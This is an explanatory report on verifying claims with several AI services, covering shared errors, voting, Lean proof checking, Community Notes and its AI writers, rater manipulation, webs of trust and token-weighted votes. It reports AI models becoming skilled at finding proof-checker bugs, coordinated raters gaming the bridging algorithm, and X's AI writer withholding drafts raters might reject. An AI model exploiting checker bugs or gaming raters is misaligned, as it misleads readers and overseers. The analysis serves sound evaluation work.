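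The number of claims the librarians need depends on how often the services are wrong. Kohli found that the effective number of votes settled after 200 to 300 items, but those models were wrong about a third of the time, which gave plenty of errors to compare. Suppose two of the librarians' services each accept 5% of false claims. Among 200 false claims, independent services would both accept about 0.5 on average, and services with a correlation of 0.3 would both accept about 3.4. By chance, the correlated pair would share no more than one error about 15% of the time, and the librarians could easily mistake it for an independent pair. With 2,000 false claims, the expected numbers are 5 and 34, which are hard to confuse.

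Few libraries could establish the correct verdicts for 2,000 false claims. They could pool results with other testers or use harder claims, on which the services make more errors. A correlation measured on hard claims applies only to hard claims, but readers most need a second opinion on those.

To find out where the shared errors come from, the librarians can rerun the claims that two services both got wrong, turning search off where the service allows it and pasting in pages that a person has collected and checked. If both services now give the right verdict, the evidence they found was probably at fault, and a service with a different search index might have caught the mistake. If both are still wrong, changing the search index will not help. The librarians then need a verifier that judges the evidence differently, and for some claims that may have to be a person.

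## Combining verifiers and deciding what people must review

Once the librarians know how often their services make the same mistakes, they have to decide how to combine several verdicts on a claim into one. The simplest option is to use the most accurate service alone. They could also publish the majority verdict, or publish the best service's verdict unless a second service objects, in which case a librarian investigates. A fourth option is to give models different roles, with some arguing for or against the claim and another auditing their arguments.

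The last three options use more computing than the first, and extra computing can improve answers even if the arrangement itself does not help. A fair comparison therefore has to include the amount of computing used as well as accuracy.

### Four arrangements on the same evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues made such a comparison in the experiment described in the previous section. They gave every method the same evidence on 300 claims. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

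| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading by a small model (9 billion parameters) | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| One reading by a larger model of the same family (27 billion) | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Majority of five readings by the small model | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Arguing and auditing roles, all filled by the small model | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
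| One reading by the small model, replaced whenever the roles reached a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

The five-reading vote and the replacement method each added nine or ten correct verdicts, at about five times the cost of a single reading. Both gains are small, and the replacement method's could be due to chance. Used alone, the roles did worse than a single reading because they reached no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the single reading had judged correctly.

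The larger model did worse because it answered "not enough information" far more often. One claim named two men whom a court had jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men, so the larger model answered "not enough information", while the small one accepted the claim. A buyer therefore can't assume that the larger model is the better verifier, though the result doesn't show that larger models are worse in general, because the researchers had developed their instructions with the small model.

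Earlier research also gives little support to debate between models. According to the review by Pavlíček and colleagues, one study found that most of the benefit credited to debate came from taking a majority vote of the models' first answers. In another, models changed correct answers to match a wrong consensus. One study that matched the amount of computation favoured debate by only 1.3 points, within its margin of error.

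Roles leave a record of quotations that a person can inspect, but a real quotation may have nothing to do with the claim. When given only passages written for other claims, the roles still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. They rejected the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals because a passage about a different story mentioned "a prank website called React 365".

### When a majority does worse than its best member

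Polling different models brings in more knowledge than asking one model five times, but it can also bring in weaker models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 43 questions.

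Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal quality probably contributed too. The weakest model scored only 57.7%, but its vote counted as much as the strongest model's. Even so, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 75%. Voting would have been sensible for a buyer who couldn't tell which model was best, but the librarians can find out with their known-answer tests.

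*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that any such combination has a limit. If every model gets a question wrong, no method that picks one of their answers can get it right, whether it takes a vote or predicts which model will be right. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 100% minus the rate at which all the models fail together. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The best single model scored 83.6%, and a perfect method of choosing among the answers would have scored 94.8%. Real methods may fall far short of that. On a separate set of questions, the best of four automatic methods for choosing a model captured only 9% of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from zero.

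The average correlation between pairs of verifiers doesn't reveal this limit. Suppose three verifiers are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims, and each pair shares 20 errors.

| | The same 20 claims mislead all three | Each pair shares a different 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which all three are wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Claims on which the majority is wrong | 20 | 60 |

The two columns have the same error rates and pairwise correlations, but the majority vote is wrong three times as often in the second, and only the first contains errors that the whole panel makes. The librarians should therefore count how often the whole panel is wrong together, as well as measuring the correlation between each pair.

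They should also interpret a low count carefully. Chen put the same 79 science questions to models with and without answer options. With options, at least one model almost always chose correctly. Without them, there were ten questions that no model answered correctly. In a large group, a few models will usually pick the right option by luck, and a yes-or-no verdict is even easier to guess.

A third study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It measured how differently 38 models write by collecting their replies to 100 open-ended prompts and compressing pairs of replies together, as in a zip file. Replies with a similar structure compress better together. After correcting for length and for the characters used, the researchers picked the 200 most diverse panels of five models and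 compared them with equally capable panels on ten benchmarks.

Under majority vote, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the matched panels gave 12.7. The diverse panels also gave slightly more correct answers (72.4 against 71.6). When at least four of the five models had to agree, the advantage disappeared, because the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were right about as often when they did answer.

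This result is compatible with the Colombian one because the two studies made different comparisons. Manrique and colleagues compared a panel of very unequal models with its best member. Tieman and Markou compared panels of equal ability with each other, so they did not show that a diverse panel beats its best member. Chen found both effects. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions. But when the models were similarly accurate, three different ones beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

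The fixed-evidence study shows that model family can be a poor guide to diversity, since using an auditor from another family made the verdicts no more independent. Pavlíček and colleagues measured the overlap of errors on a scale interpreted like φ, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete overlap. The overlap was 0.78 between the larger Qwen model and a Gemma model from another developer, but only 0.52 between the two Qwen models. The roles' verdicts scored 0.54 against the larger Qwen model's own verdicts with a Gemma auditor and 0.43 with a Qwen auditor, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairing a model that often abstained with one that seldom did made more difference. Tieman and Markou measured what the models wrote instead of relying on family names.

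The librarians should therefore use their most accurate service alone unless several services are about equally accurate. In that case a vote may help, and they should choose the services that fail together least often.

### Using the second verifier to raise objections

A verification service can send a claim to a person whenever a model objects, rather than letting the majority overrule the objection. In the Colombian study, sending every disputed question to an expert would have caught at least 43 of the vote's 48 errors. But the models disagreed on at least 205 of the 305 questions, so experts would have had to review at least two-thirds of the test. Fifteen models are far too many for most purposes if any one of them can trigger a review.

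The counts published by Pavlíček and colleagues show the possible benefit of a single objector. The roles contradicted the small model's verdict, or supplied one where it had failed to answer, on 34 of the 300 claims. Letting the roles overrule the model corrected 16 errors and introduced seven. On the other 11 claims, both were wrong. If a person had investigated all 34 claims and always found the right verdict, 213 verdicts would have been correct, compared with 195 when the roles overruled the model and 196 with the five-reading vote.

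An objector can be less accurate than the main verifier because it never changes a verdict by itself, but its false alarms still take up reviewers' time.

### What passes when two verifiers agree

Suppose two services check the same 10,000 yes-or-no claims. One is wrong on 10% of them and the other on 5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. A librarian investigates every disagreement, and the library publishes every verdict on which the services agree. The table applies the previous section's formula for false agreement to all the claims, true and false.

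| | Correlation of 0.3 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first service is wrong | 754 | 950 |
| Only the second service is wrong | 254 | 450 |
| Disagreements that go to people | 1,008 | 1,400 |
| Shared errors that pass | 246 | 50 |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 2.7% | 0.6% |

Correlated errors make this system look better than it is. The services disagree less often and reviewers have less to do, but almost five times as many errors pass. An operator who tracked only disagreements would see them fall from 1,400 to about 1,010 and think the system had improved.

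The reviews are still worthwhile. Relying on the better service alone would result in 500 published errors. Investigating the disagreements cuts that to 246 if the reviewers are always right, which is about four reviews for each error removed. But the better service is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, so a hurried reviewer could accept its answer every time and seem fairly reliable, which would put the total back at 500.

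To estimate how many errors the services share, the librarians draw 300 claims at random from the 8,992 on which the services agreed. They research these claims without seeing the verdicts, and should find about eight shared errors. They would expect fewer than two if the services erred independently. They would then estimate that all the agreed claims contain about 240 shared errors, although the true number could plausibly be between 120 and 470.

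The audit corrects only the eight errors it finds, so its main use is to show how common errors are and what kinds occur. If six of the eight involve an old test result that both services treated as new, the librarians can check the date of every test result in the claims the services agreed on. A person should review claims that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as those about medicines, even when the services agree.

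Auditing 300 claims adds about 30% to the reviewers' work. If they don't have time for that, the library could leave 300 of the disagreements unreviewed and publish the better service's verdict on them, but this would let through about 76 more errors. That is a lot to accept every time. Without any audit, though, nobody would know about the 246, so the librarians might audit a smaller sample in most months and a full one a few times a year.

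### Checks that differ in kind

Chen's limit applies to methods that choose among answers the models have already given. A person who reads the same web pages as the models may make the same mistake. A check that uses different information can catch errors that all the models share.

The claim about the town's water allows several such checks. The laboratory's report, a primary record, establishes what the laboratory found but not whether the sample came from the right tap. Arithmetic can test a claim that lead levels have tripled. If they rose from 4 to 9 micrograms per litre, and both measurements are right, the claim is false. A librarian can also pay to have a new sample tested, which doesn't depend on the company's records but measures today's water, not last week's. A resident may know something no web page mentions, such as that another company supplies the street in the photograph,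 but may also be repeating a rumour.

These checks have an advantage over another AI service because they usually fail for different reasons, but a single mistake can still affect several of them. If a technician mislabeled the bottle, the laboratory's report and any calculation based on it are wrong. Before counting two checks as separate, the librarians should ask what single mistake could make both wrong.

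### A proof that outsiders could check again

Mathematics allows a stricter check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step of a formal proof must pass a check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose small core program, the kernel, checks each step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

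They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the proof. Experts had confirmed that the formal statement in Mathlib was the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, including some that outsiders wrote in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

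Anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the exported proof, the file fingerprints, the logs and the commands in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The fastest checker finished in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Two older checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof, which Sutherland recorded separately from a pass or a rejection. Michael Rubinstein got the same result at the University of Waterloo and published his scripts, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He later ran six checkers on a 76,000-line version of the proof, and all six accepted it.

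The check is repeatable because the file contains the whole argument, the rules are fixed and public, and the statement was settled separately from the proof. Nobody has to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. People must review only a two-line statement and the definitions behind it, instead of 17 million lines.

That remaining review is essential. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles, but is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The statement can also be long. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines some of the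 groups.

Accepting a formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating an argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning to get the code to compile. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow did not match its written proof.

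Even separate proof checkers can accept the same invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but both Lean's kernel and a separate checker called nanoda accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura traces this to two unrelated bugs. A third checker had the same bug as the kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the kernel's design. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught such an error after a kernel missed it.

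De Moura replies that getting past both programs took two separate bugs, and that nanoda's programmers had already fixed theirs in a newer version. This is a fair defence of using several checkers, but it assumes nobody is looking for bugs to combine. A proof that exploits one bug in each checker can pass them all, however rarely they fail together on ordinary proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, although he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked.

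Breitner responded with a checker that has been proved unable to accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this checker and a version translated into another programming language, in case the first language's software has a bug. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about the new checker, so relying on the new checker still requires some trust in the official kernel. Both the new checker and nanoda accepted the Riemann proof.

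Most factual claims can't be checked this way. Before a computer could check whether the mayor hid the test result, people would have to agree on what counts as hiding it, and no set of axioms implies what the mayor knew on a particular day. The evidence is also incomplete, so a new email could change the verdict. A computer can confirm that 9 is greater than a legal limit of 5, but somebody has to establish that the water contained 9 micrograms of lead per litre.

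The librarians can still borrow some of the method. They can settle the exact wording of the claim before anyone looks for evidence, save every document they use, and publish each step from the documents to the verdict. Librarians elsewhere could then repeat the reasoning and find where they disagree, although they would still have to decide whether to believe the documents.

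## Spreading verification across many people and organisations

A county library that publishes every step of its checks lets librarians elsewhere repeat them, but it still decides which claims to check and what appears on its website. Verification involves five jobs that different parties can do: choosing claims, writing verdicts, rating those verdicts, running the algorithm that combines the ratings, and publishing the result. Sharing out one job does not share out the others. A company could let a million volunteers rate verdicts and still prevent an awkward claim from getting a verdict by controlling which claims reach the volunteers.

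Community Notes, the correction programme on X, is the largest attempt to share out these jobs. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar programmes.

### How Community Notes decides what to publish

A user who thinks a post is misleading can ask for a note. A contributor then writes one, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source. Other contributors choose which notes to rate and mark each one helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's software recalculates the scores every hour, and a note that scores high enough appears beneath the post for everyone. Its status can still change for two weeks.

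If a simple majority decided, the larger political side could publish whatever it liked. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, a rule that publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The algorithm counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating from five numbers:

predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

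The software estimates helpfulness and viewpoint by finding the values that best reproduce all the ratings people have given, without being told anyone's politics. Raters who keep disagreeing end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. The software also penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so when either could explain a note's support, it mostly attributes that support to viewpoint. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), X's basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

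Suppose three notes correct the post about the town's water. The general level is 0.2, and every rater has a leniency of zero and a viewpoint of either +0.8 or −0.8. Each note has plenty of ratings.

| Note | Ratings from the +0.8 side | Ratings from the −0.8 side | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.63 | No |
| Liked by one side, unrated by the other | 1 | None | 0.19 | 0.76 | No |
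| Liked by both sides | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |

A helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.625 reproduce both sides' ratings of the first note exactly (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0). A thousand more supporters from the same side would not change these values. Many pairs of values would fit the second note's ratings, and the unequal penalties select one that attributes most of the support to viewpoint.

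The penalty on helpfulness also delays notes until they have enough ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. The note that both sides like has an average support of 0.8 above the general level, so it reaches 0.4 after nine real ratings. A note with an average support of 0.5 needs 36 to reach the same level. This protects readers from notes that a few people happened to like, but a good note on a little-read post may never collect enough ratings.

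X has added more checks and a second scoring model to this core. It publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the algorithm, but only X can change it or put a note on the site.

### How AI writers took over the supply of notes

In July 2025 X announced that AI systems could write Community Notes too. Keith Coleman, the X vice-president who runs the programme, described the approach as "AI helping humans, with humans deciding" (The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). A day earlier, Li, De and colleagues, a group of X staff and academics, had proposed the same division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025).

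Outsiders led AI note writing on Community Notes at first. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes the team that built the writer behind the first AI note that raters approved. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* reported that within about 80 days of the first AI writers' arrival, an AI account named "zesty walnut grackle" had 174 helpful notes, compared with 105 for the leading human. At that stage, according to Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to a count by Indicator, which thought the power to correct posts was passing to a few hobbyists and researchers.

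Then X revealed that it was running the main AI writer itself. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's engineers, describes this system, called the Community Writer. Between 2 and 29 June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing*, a column for Indicator, that by September the Community Writer's six accounts were responsible for 55% of helpful notes and more than 90% of all AI-written ones.

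The Community Writer takes posts from lists that X compiles and predicts which could get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok research those posts and write drafts. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. After submitting a note, the software checks the note's ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail. In June the software produced about 240,000 drafts, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 published.

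A reader who checks Grok's own answer against the note beneath a post may therefore be comparing two outputs of the same model family.

### What X still controls

Miller and colleagues reply that AI changes how contributors write notes but not how X selects them, because human raters still decide. They add that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and has the same limits as every other AI writer, and that its code is open source.

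AI note writers face strict limits. A new writer must pass tests on 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must pass a check by a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the claim without giving an opinion. After that, the writer may submit 50 notes a day if its helpful notes exceed its unhelpful ones by 10% of its recent total, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%. Of 65 accounts that began the tests, 32 went on to submit notes to raters and 19 were still active.

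X still has advantages when everyone follows the same rules. DiResta points out that X's engineers can use Grok and search X for free, while outsiders have to pay. X also bars outsiders from using its content to train or fine-tune a large general-purpose model, whereas one of the Community Writer's two versions of Grok was specially trained on Community Notes data. DiResta runs a competing AI writer, so she has a stake, but Miller and colleagues describe both the ban and the special training themselves.

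X's influence over which claims get checked matters more for readers. The lists of posts for AI writers are based on users' requests and on signals such as people asking Grok about a post, but X decides how much each signal counts. Raters can reject any note that X's software proposes, but if a post gets no note, they have nothing to rate.

Human writers remain a partial check on this, since they can write about any post. In June, 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal, while on another 42% only AI had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues take the latter to mean that people were satisfied with the AI's note, but a decline in the number of active human writers would have the same effect.

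### Whether AI notes are any good

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, examines the 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. X published 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes were judged helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones.

Part of this gap probably comes from selection. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, and they risk losing their quota if they write poor notes. The gap may also have narrowed as AI writers produced more. DiResta puts the success rate of X's accounts at about 9% in September 2026, counting the notes they deleted. Some of the most prolific human writers had higher rates.

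Li and Bakker controlled for more of these differences in a field trial, running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X published a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1% against 18.0%), but the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Li and Bakker therefore compared the ratings themselves, on the scale from 0 to 1. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored higher (0.21 against 0.18).

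All these figures measure whether raters found the notes helpful, and a persuasive but mistaken note could score well. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it appeared before AI writers joined. The Community Writer was trained on what raters had approved, so its notes need the same kind of accuracy check.

### Missing notes on partisan claims

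A bridging algorithm can't publish a correct note that one side refuses to accept. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. Influencers posted screenshots of the Associated Press website updating its vote counts and claimed that someone was rigging the count against candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed this, and both human and AI writers submitted notes, but none passed.

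DiResta's bot also has trouble finding evidence. Many state and local government websites block automated programs, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist to report what an election official has already published.

Two counts suggest that missing notes are common during elections. Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts and found that 209 (74%) did not display the accurate notes that contributors had written (Fortune, 2024). In October 2026, NewsGuard examined posts that spread false claims about the midterm elections and found that only 13 carried notes, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

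IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) shows that X failed to flag 93.1% of posts spreading false claims, although NewsGuard described the figure as a share of the claims themselves. The percentages imply a sample of about 188 posts. Posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims (85%) had no notes. Musk had promoted at least four of the false claims without receiving a note. The count doesn't show how often contributors proposed notes that failed to pass, so it can't show whether notes were missing because too few people wrote them or because raters disagreed.

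A missing note at least doesn't assert anything false. X designed the algorithm to show a note only when there is broad agreement on it, which may be why people on both sides trust the notes that do appear. But readers of partisan claims get the least help, and falsehoods may matter most there. The Community Writer could make this worse. It drops drafts that it predicts raters will reject, so raters may never see a sound correction that one side would dislike.

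Published notes are also often late. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for notes up to January 2025, and most people who see a post do so within that time.

### Raters who act in bad faith

Truong and colleagues tested the published algorithm on simulated ratings, because in a simulation the true quality of every note is known. Each simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Even when all the raters were honest, at least 30% of the helpful notes went unpublished in realistic conditions.

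They then added raters who marked down notes they could see were good. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, no helpful note was published. X's software removes raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but at that level the dishonest raters had changed the outcomes, so they no longer stood out. A coordinated group could also suppress only the notes that favoured one side. A group making up 5% to 19% of raters was enough to block 90% of the notes it targeted, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

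These shares may overstate how hard an attack would be. The programme had about 1.15 million raters in mid-2025, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts, but a group that concentrated on a few notes would presumably need far fewer. However, the simulations left out some of X's additional defences.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, July 2026) showed that coordinated accounts could also promote bad notes by making them appear to have support from both sides. Using past data, the paper estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the helpfulness threshold. It examined only the core algorithm, and X has since added countermeasures. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so outsiders still need to test whether the countermeasures are sufficient. X publishes the data that makes such tests possible, but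 this also helps people who want to cheat.

False identities are the easiest way to assemble a group of coordinated raters. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, contributors must have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Conditions like these make false raters harder to create, but they don't stop real people from coordinating.

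### Publishing by precedent

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed releasing good notes that are held back only by too few ratings. He found 178,783 unpublished notes that met every other core condition and would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get those ratings. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

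His rule compares a new note with notes that X has already published or rejected. It describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong views. To qualify, a new note must match or beat at least five published notes on all eight numbers, and no rejected note may match or beat it on all eight. The new note also needs a minimum amount of support, and it must still qualify after the software adds one imaginary rating that opposes it as strongly as possible. The earlier notes can be about any subject, because the rule compares ratings, not what the notes say.

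Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It would have published 105,019 of them, while X published 91,670. The two sets shared 69,074 notes, and the rule would have published half of those at least 0.9 hours earlier than X did. To judge quality, he used ratings from contributors whom X had asked to rate notes at random. They found 85.8% of the rule's additional notes helpful, compared with 86.5% of the notes that only X had published and 90.8% of all X's published notes.

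The new rule is faster, but about a third of the additional notes no longer qualified once all their ratings had arrived. It also reduces one risk of manipulation and increases another. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of targeted notes under X's system but 5.6% with the new rule added. Five accounts working together could promote 4.0% of their targets under X's system and 17.7% with the new rule. The rule would also do little for a correction that one party rejects, because a note would still need as much support from each side as earlier notes had.

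### Webs of trust

Community Notes gives everyone the same verdict. In a web of trust, each reader chooses whom to trust, and software follows the links from those people to the ones they trust in turn. Two readers can therefore get different answers to the same question.

Suppose a reader gives the county library a trust score of 0.9 out of 1, and the library gives a chemist at the water laboratory 0.8. The software multiplies the two and gives the chemist's verdict a weight of 0.72 for that reader. Each further link reduces the weight, which makes sense because the reader knows less about people further away. But multiplying the scores assumes that someone reliable about facts is also good at judging other people, which is often untrue.

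This design handles false identities well if it limits how trust spreads. A fraudster can create a thousand accounts that vouch for one another and claim the water passed, but they have no weight until someone in the reader's network trusts one of them. Suppose the reader trusts a careless friend at 0.9, and the friend trusts one of the accounts at 0.2. That account then has a weight of 0.18. If it could pass its full weight to each of the others, the fakes would have a combined weight of about 180 and would outweigh the chemist. A safer rule is that each account must divide its trust among the accounts it vouches for, so all the fakes together can pass on no more than 0.18.

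The best-known web of trust grew up around PGP, an email encryption program from the early 1990s. Its users sign one another's encryption keys to confirm who owns them, but few people outside technical circles ever did this. In 2019 vandals attached so many worthless signatures to two developers' keys that some software could no longer load them. The attack worked even though the signatures earned no trust, because the servers that stored the keys accepted signatures from anyone. PGP signatures confirm only who someone is, while a verification network needs people to judge who is reliable, which is harder.

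A web of trust has no central administrator who could take over everyone's verdicts. If a small group captured one member, as happened to Croatian Wikipedia, readers could stop trusting that member. But power can still concentrate without anyone planning it. If most readers' links lead to the county library, the library's mistakes reach most readers, who may not notice because the same verdict arrives through several friends. People can also choose to trust only those who share their politics, and would then never see the disagreement that a bridging algorithm looks for.

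### Votes weighted by tokens

Another design makes people risk money on their verdicts. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people buy shares that pay a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For many questions, Polymarket relies on a system called UMA to rule on whether the event happened.

Under UMA's rules, someone proposes an answer and pays a deposit. If nobody objects within a short period, usually about two hours, the answer stands. An objector must also pay a deposit. If the dispute continues, it goes to a vote of people who hold UMA's digital tokens, with each vote weighted by the tokens behind it. Voters in the majority earn a reward, and those in the minority lose a small part of their holding. The designers reasoned that honest voters would converge on the truth because it is the easiest answer to agree on, and that large holders would avoid false verdicts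 because these would reduce the value of their own tokens.

A dispute in March 2025 showed how this can fail. Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The two governments did not sign one until 30 April, but token holders voted to settle the question as "yes". Traders who examined the public voting record reported that one holder had cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the question, but refused refunds on the grounds that the market itself had not malfunctioned.

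A holder with a quarter of the vote can't win alone, so others must have voted "yes" too. Some may have thought that the governments had agreed in substance. But a holder with 25% of the vote needs only a little over a third of the remaining votes to win (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5). The penalty for being in the minority also gives smaller holders a reason to follow a large one, whatever they believe.

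Creating false identities gives a voter no extra weight in this system, because five million tokens count the same in three accounts as in three thousand, though splitting them makes it harder to see how much one person holds. But anyone can buy votes. Five million tokens were about a quarter of the vote, so about 20 million were used to vote. At an assumed price of one dollar per token, a buyer would need just over $10 million for a majority, but could sell the tokens afterwards and lose only the fall in their price. The system is safe only while that loss exceeds what the buyer would earn from a false verdict.

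In August 2025 UMA began accepting proposed answers to Polymarket's questions only from an approved list of people with good records. This probably reduces careless proposals, but it doesn't change how votes are weighted.

### Sharing the work among libraries

The three designs leave different jobs with a single party.

| Job | Community Notes on X | Web of trust | UMA votes for Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
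| Choosing claims | Users, but X ranks posts for AI writers | Any member | Polymarket |
| Writing verdicts | Any contributor, but X's software writes over half of those published | Any member | Approved proposers |
| Rating verdicts | Volunteers | People each reader trusts | Token holders, by size of holding |
| Running the algorithm | X, with public code and data | Each reader's software | Public code on a blockchain |
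| Publishing | X | Any member | Polymarket |

Suppose twenty county libraries want to share their checks without putting any one library in charge of any of these jobs. Any library can add a claim to a common list. Two libraries research the claim and write a verdict, and the others rate the verdict. The network publishes every rating and the formula for combining them, so that each library can calculate the result itself. Each library then posts the verdict on its own website, along with any dissent. A library that disagrees with the network's verdict on the town's water can say so publicly without anyone's permission.

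False identities are a small problem here, because everyone knows which libraries exist and each has one vote. Concentrated power is harder to see. If sixteen of the twenty libraries paste the verdict into the same chatbot and copy its rating, sixteen votes come from one source. The libraries should therefore record how each rating was made, and count all ratings from the same AI service as one.

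## Publishing, correcting and replacing verdicts

Even twenty libraries that research and rate claims separately will sometimes publish a wrong verdict. Suppose the post about the town's water was right, and a sample from the school's tap did fail its lead test. The libraries marked the claim "refuted" because they found a laboratory report showing a pass, and nobody noticed that the report covered a different tap. Fifty other websites then reused the verdict. The earlier safeguards have missed this error, so outsiders need a way to find it and the libraries need a way to undo it.

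### What to publish with a verdict

A good record lets a stranger find the mistake without asking the service anything.

| Field | Entry for the water claim |
|---|---|
| Claim, as checked | The town's tap water failed a lead test in the week of 2 March |
| Verdict and time | Refuted, 10 March, 14:05 |
| Evidence | Saved copy of the laboratory's report, with the quotation "Sampling point: pumping station. Lead: pass" |
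| System | Version numbers of the model, the instructions and the search system |
| Confidence | 90% |
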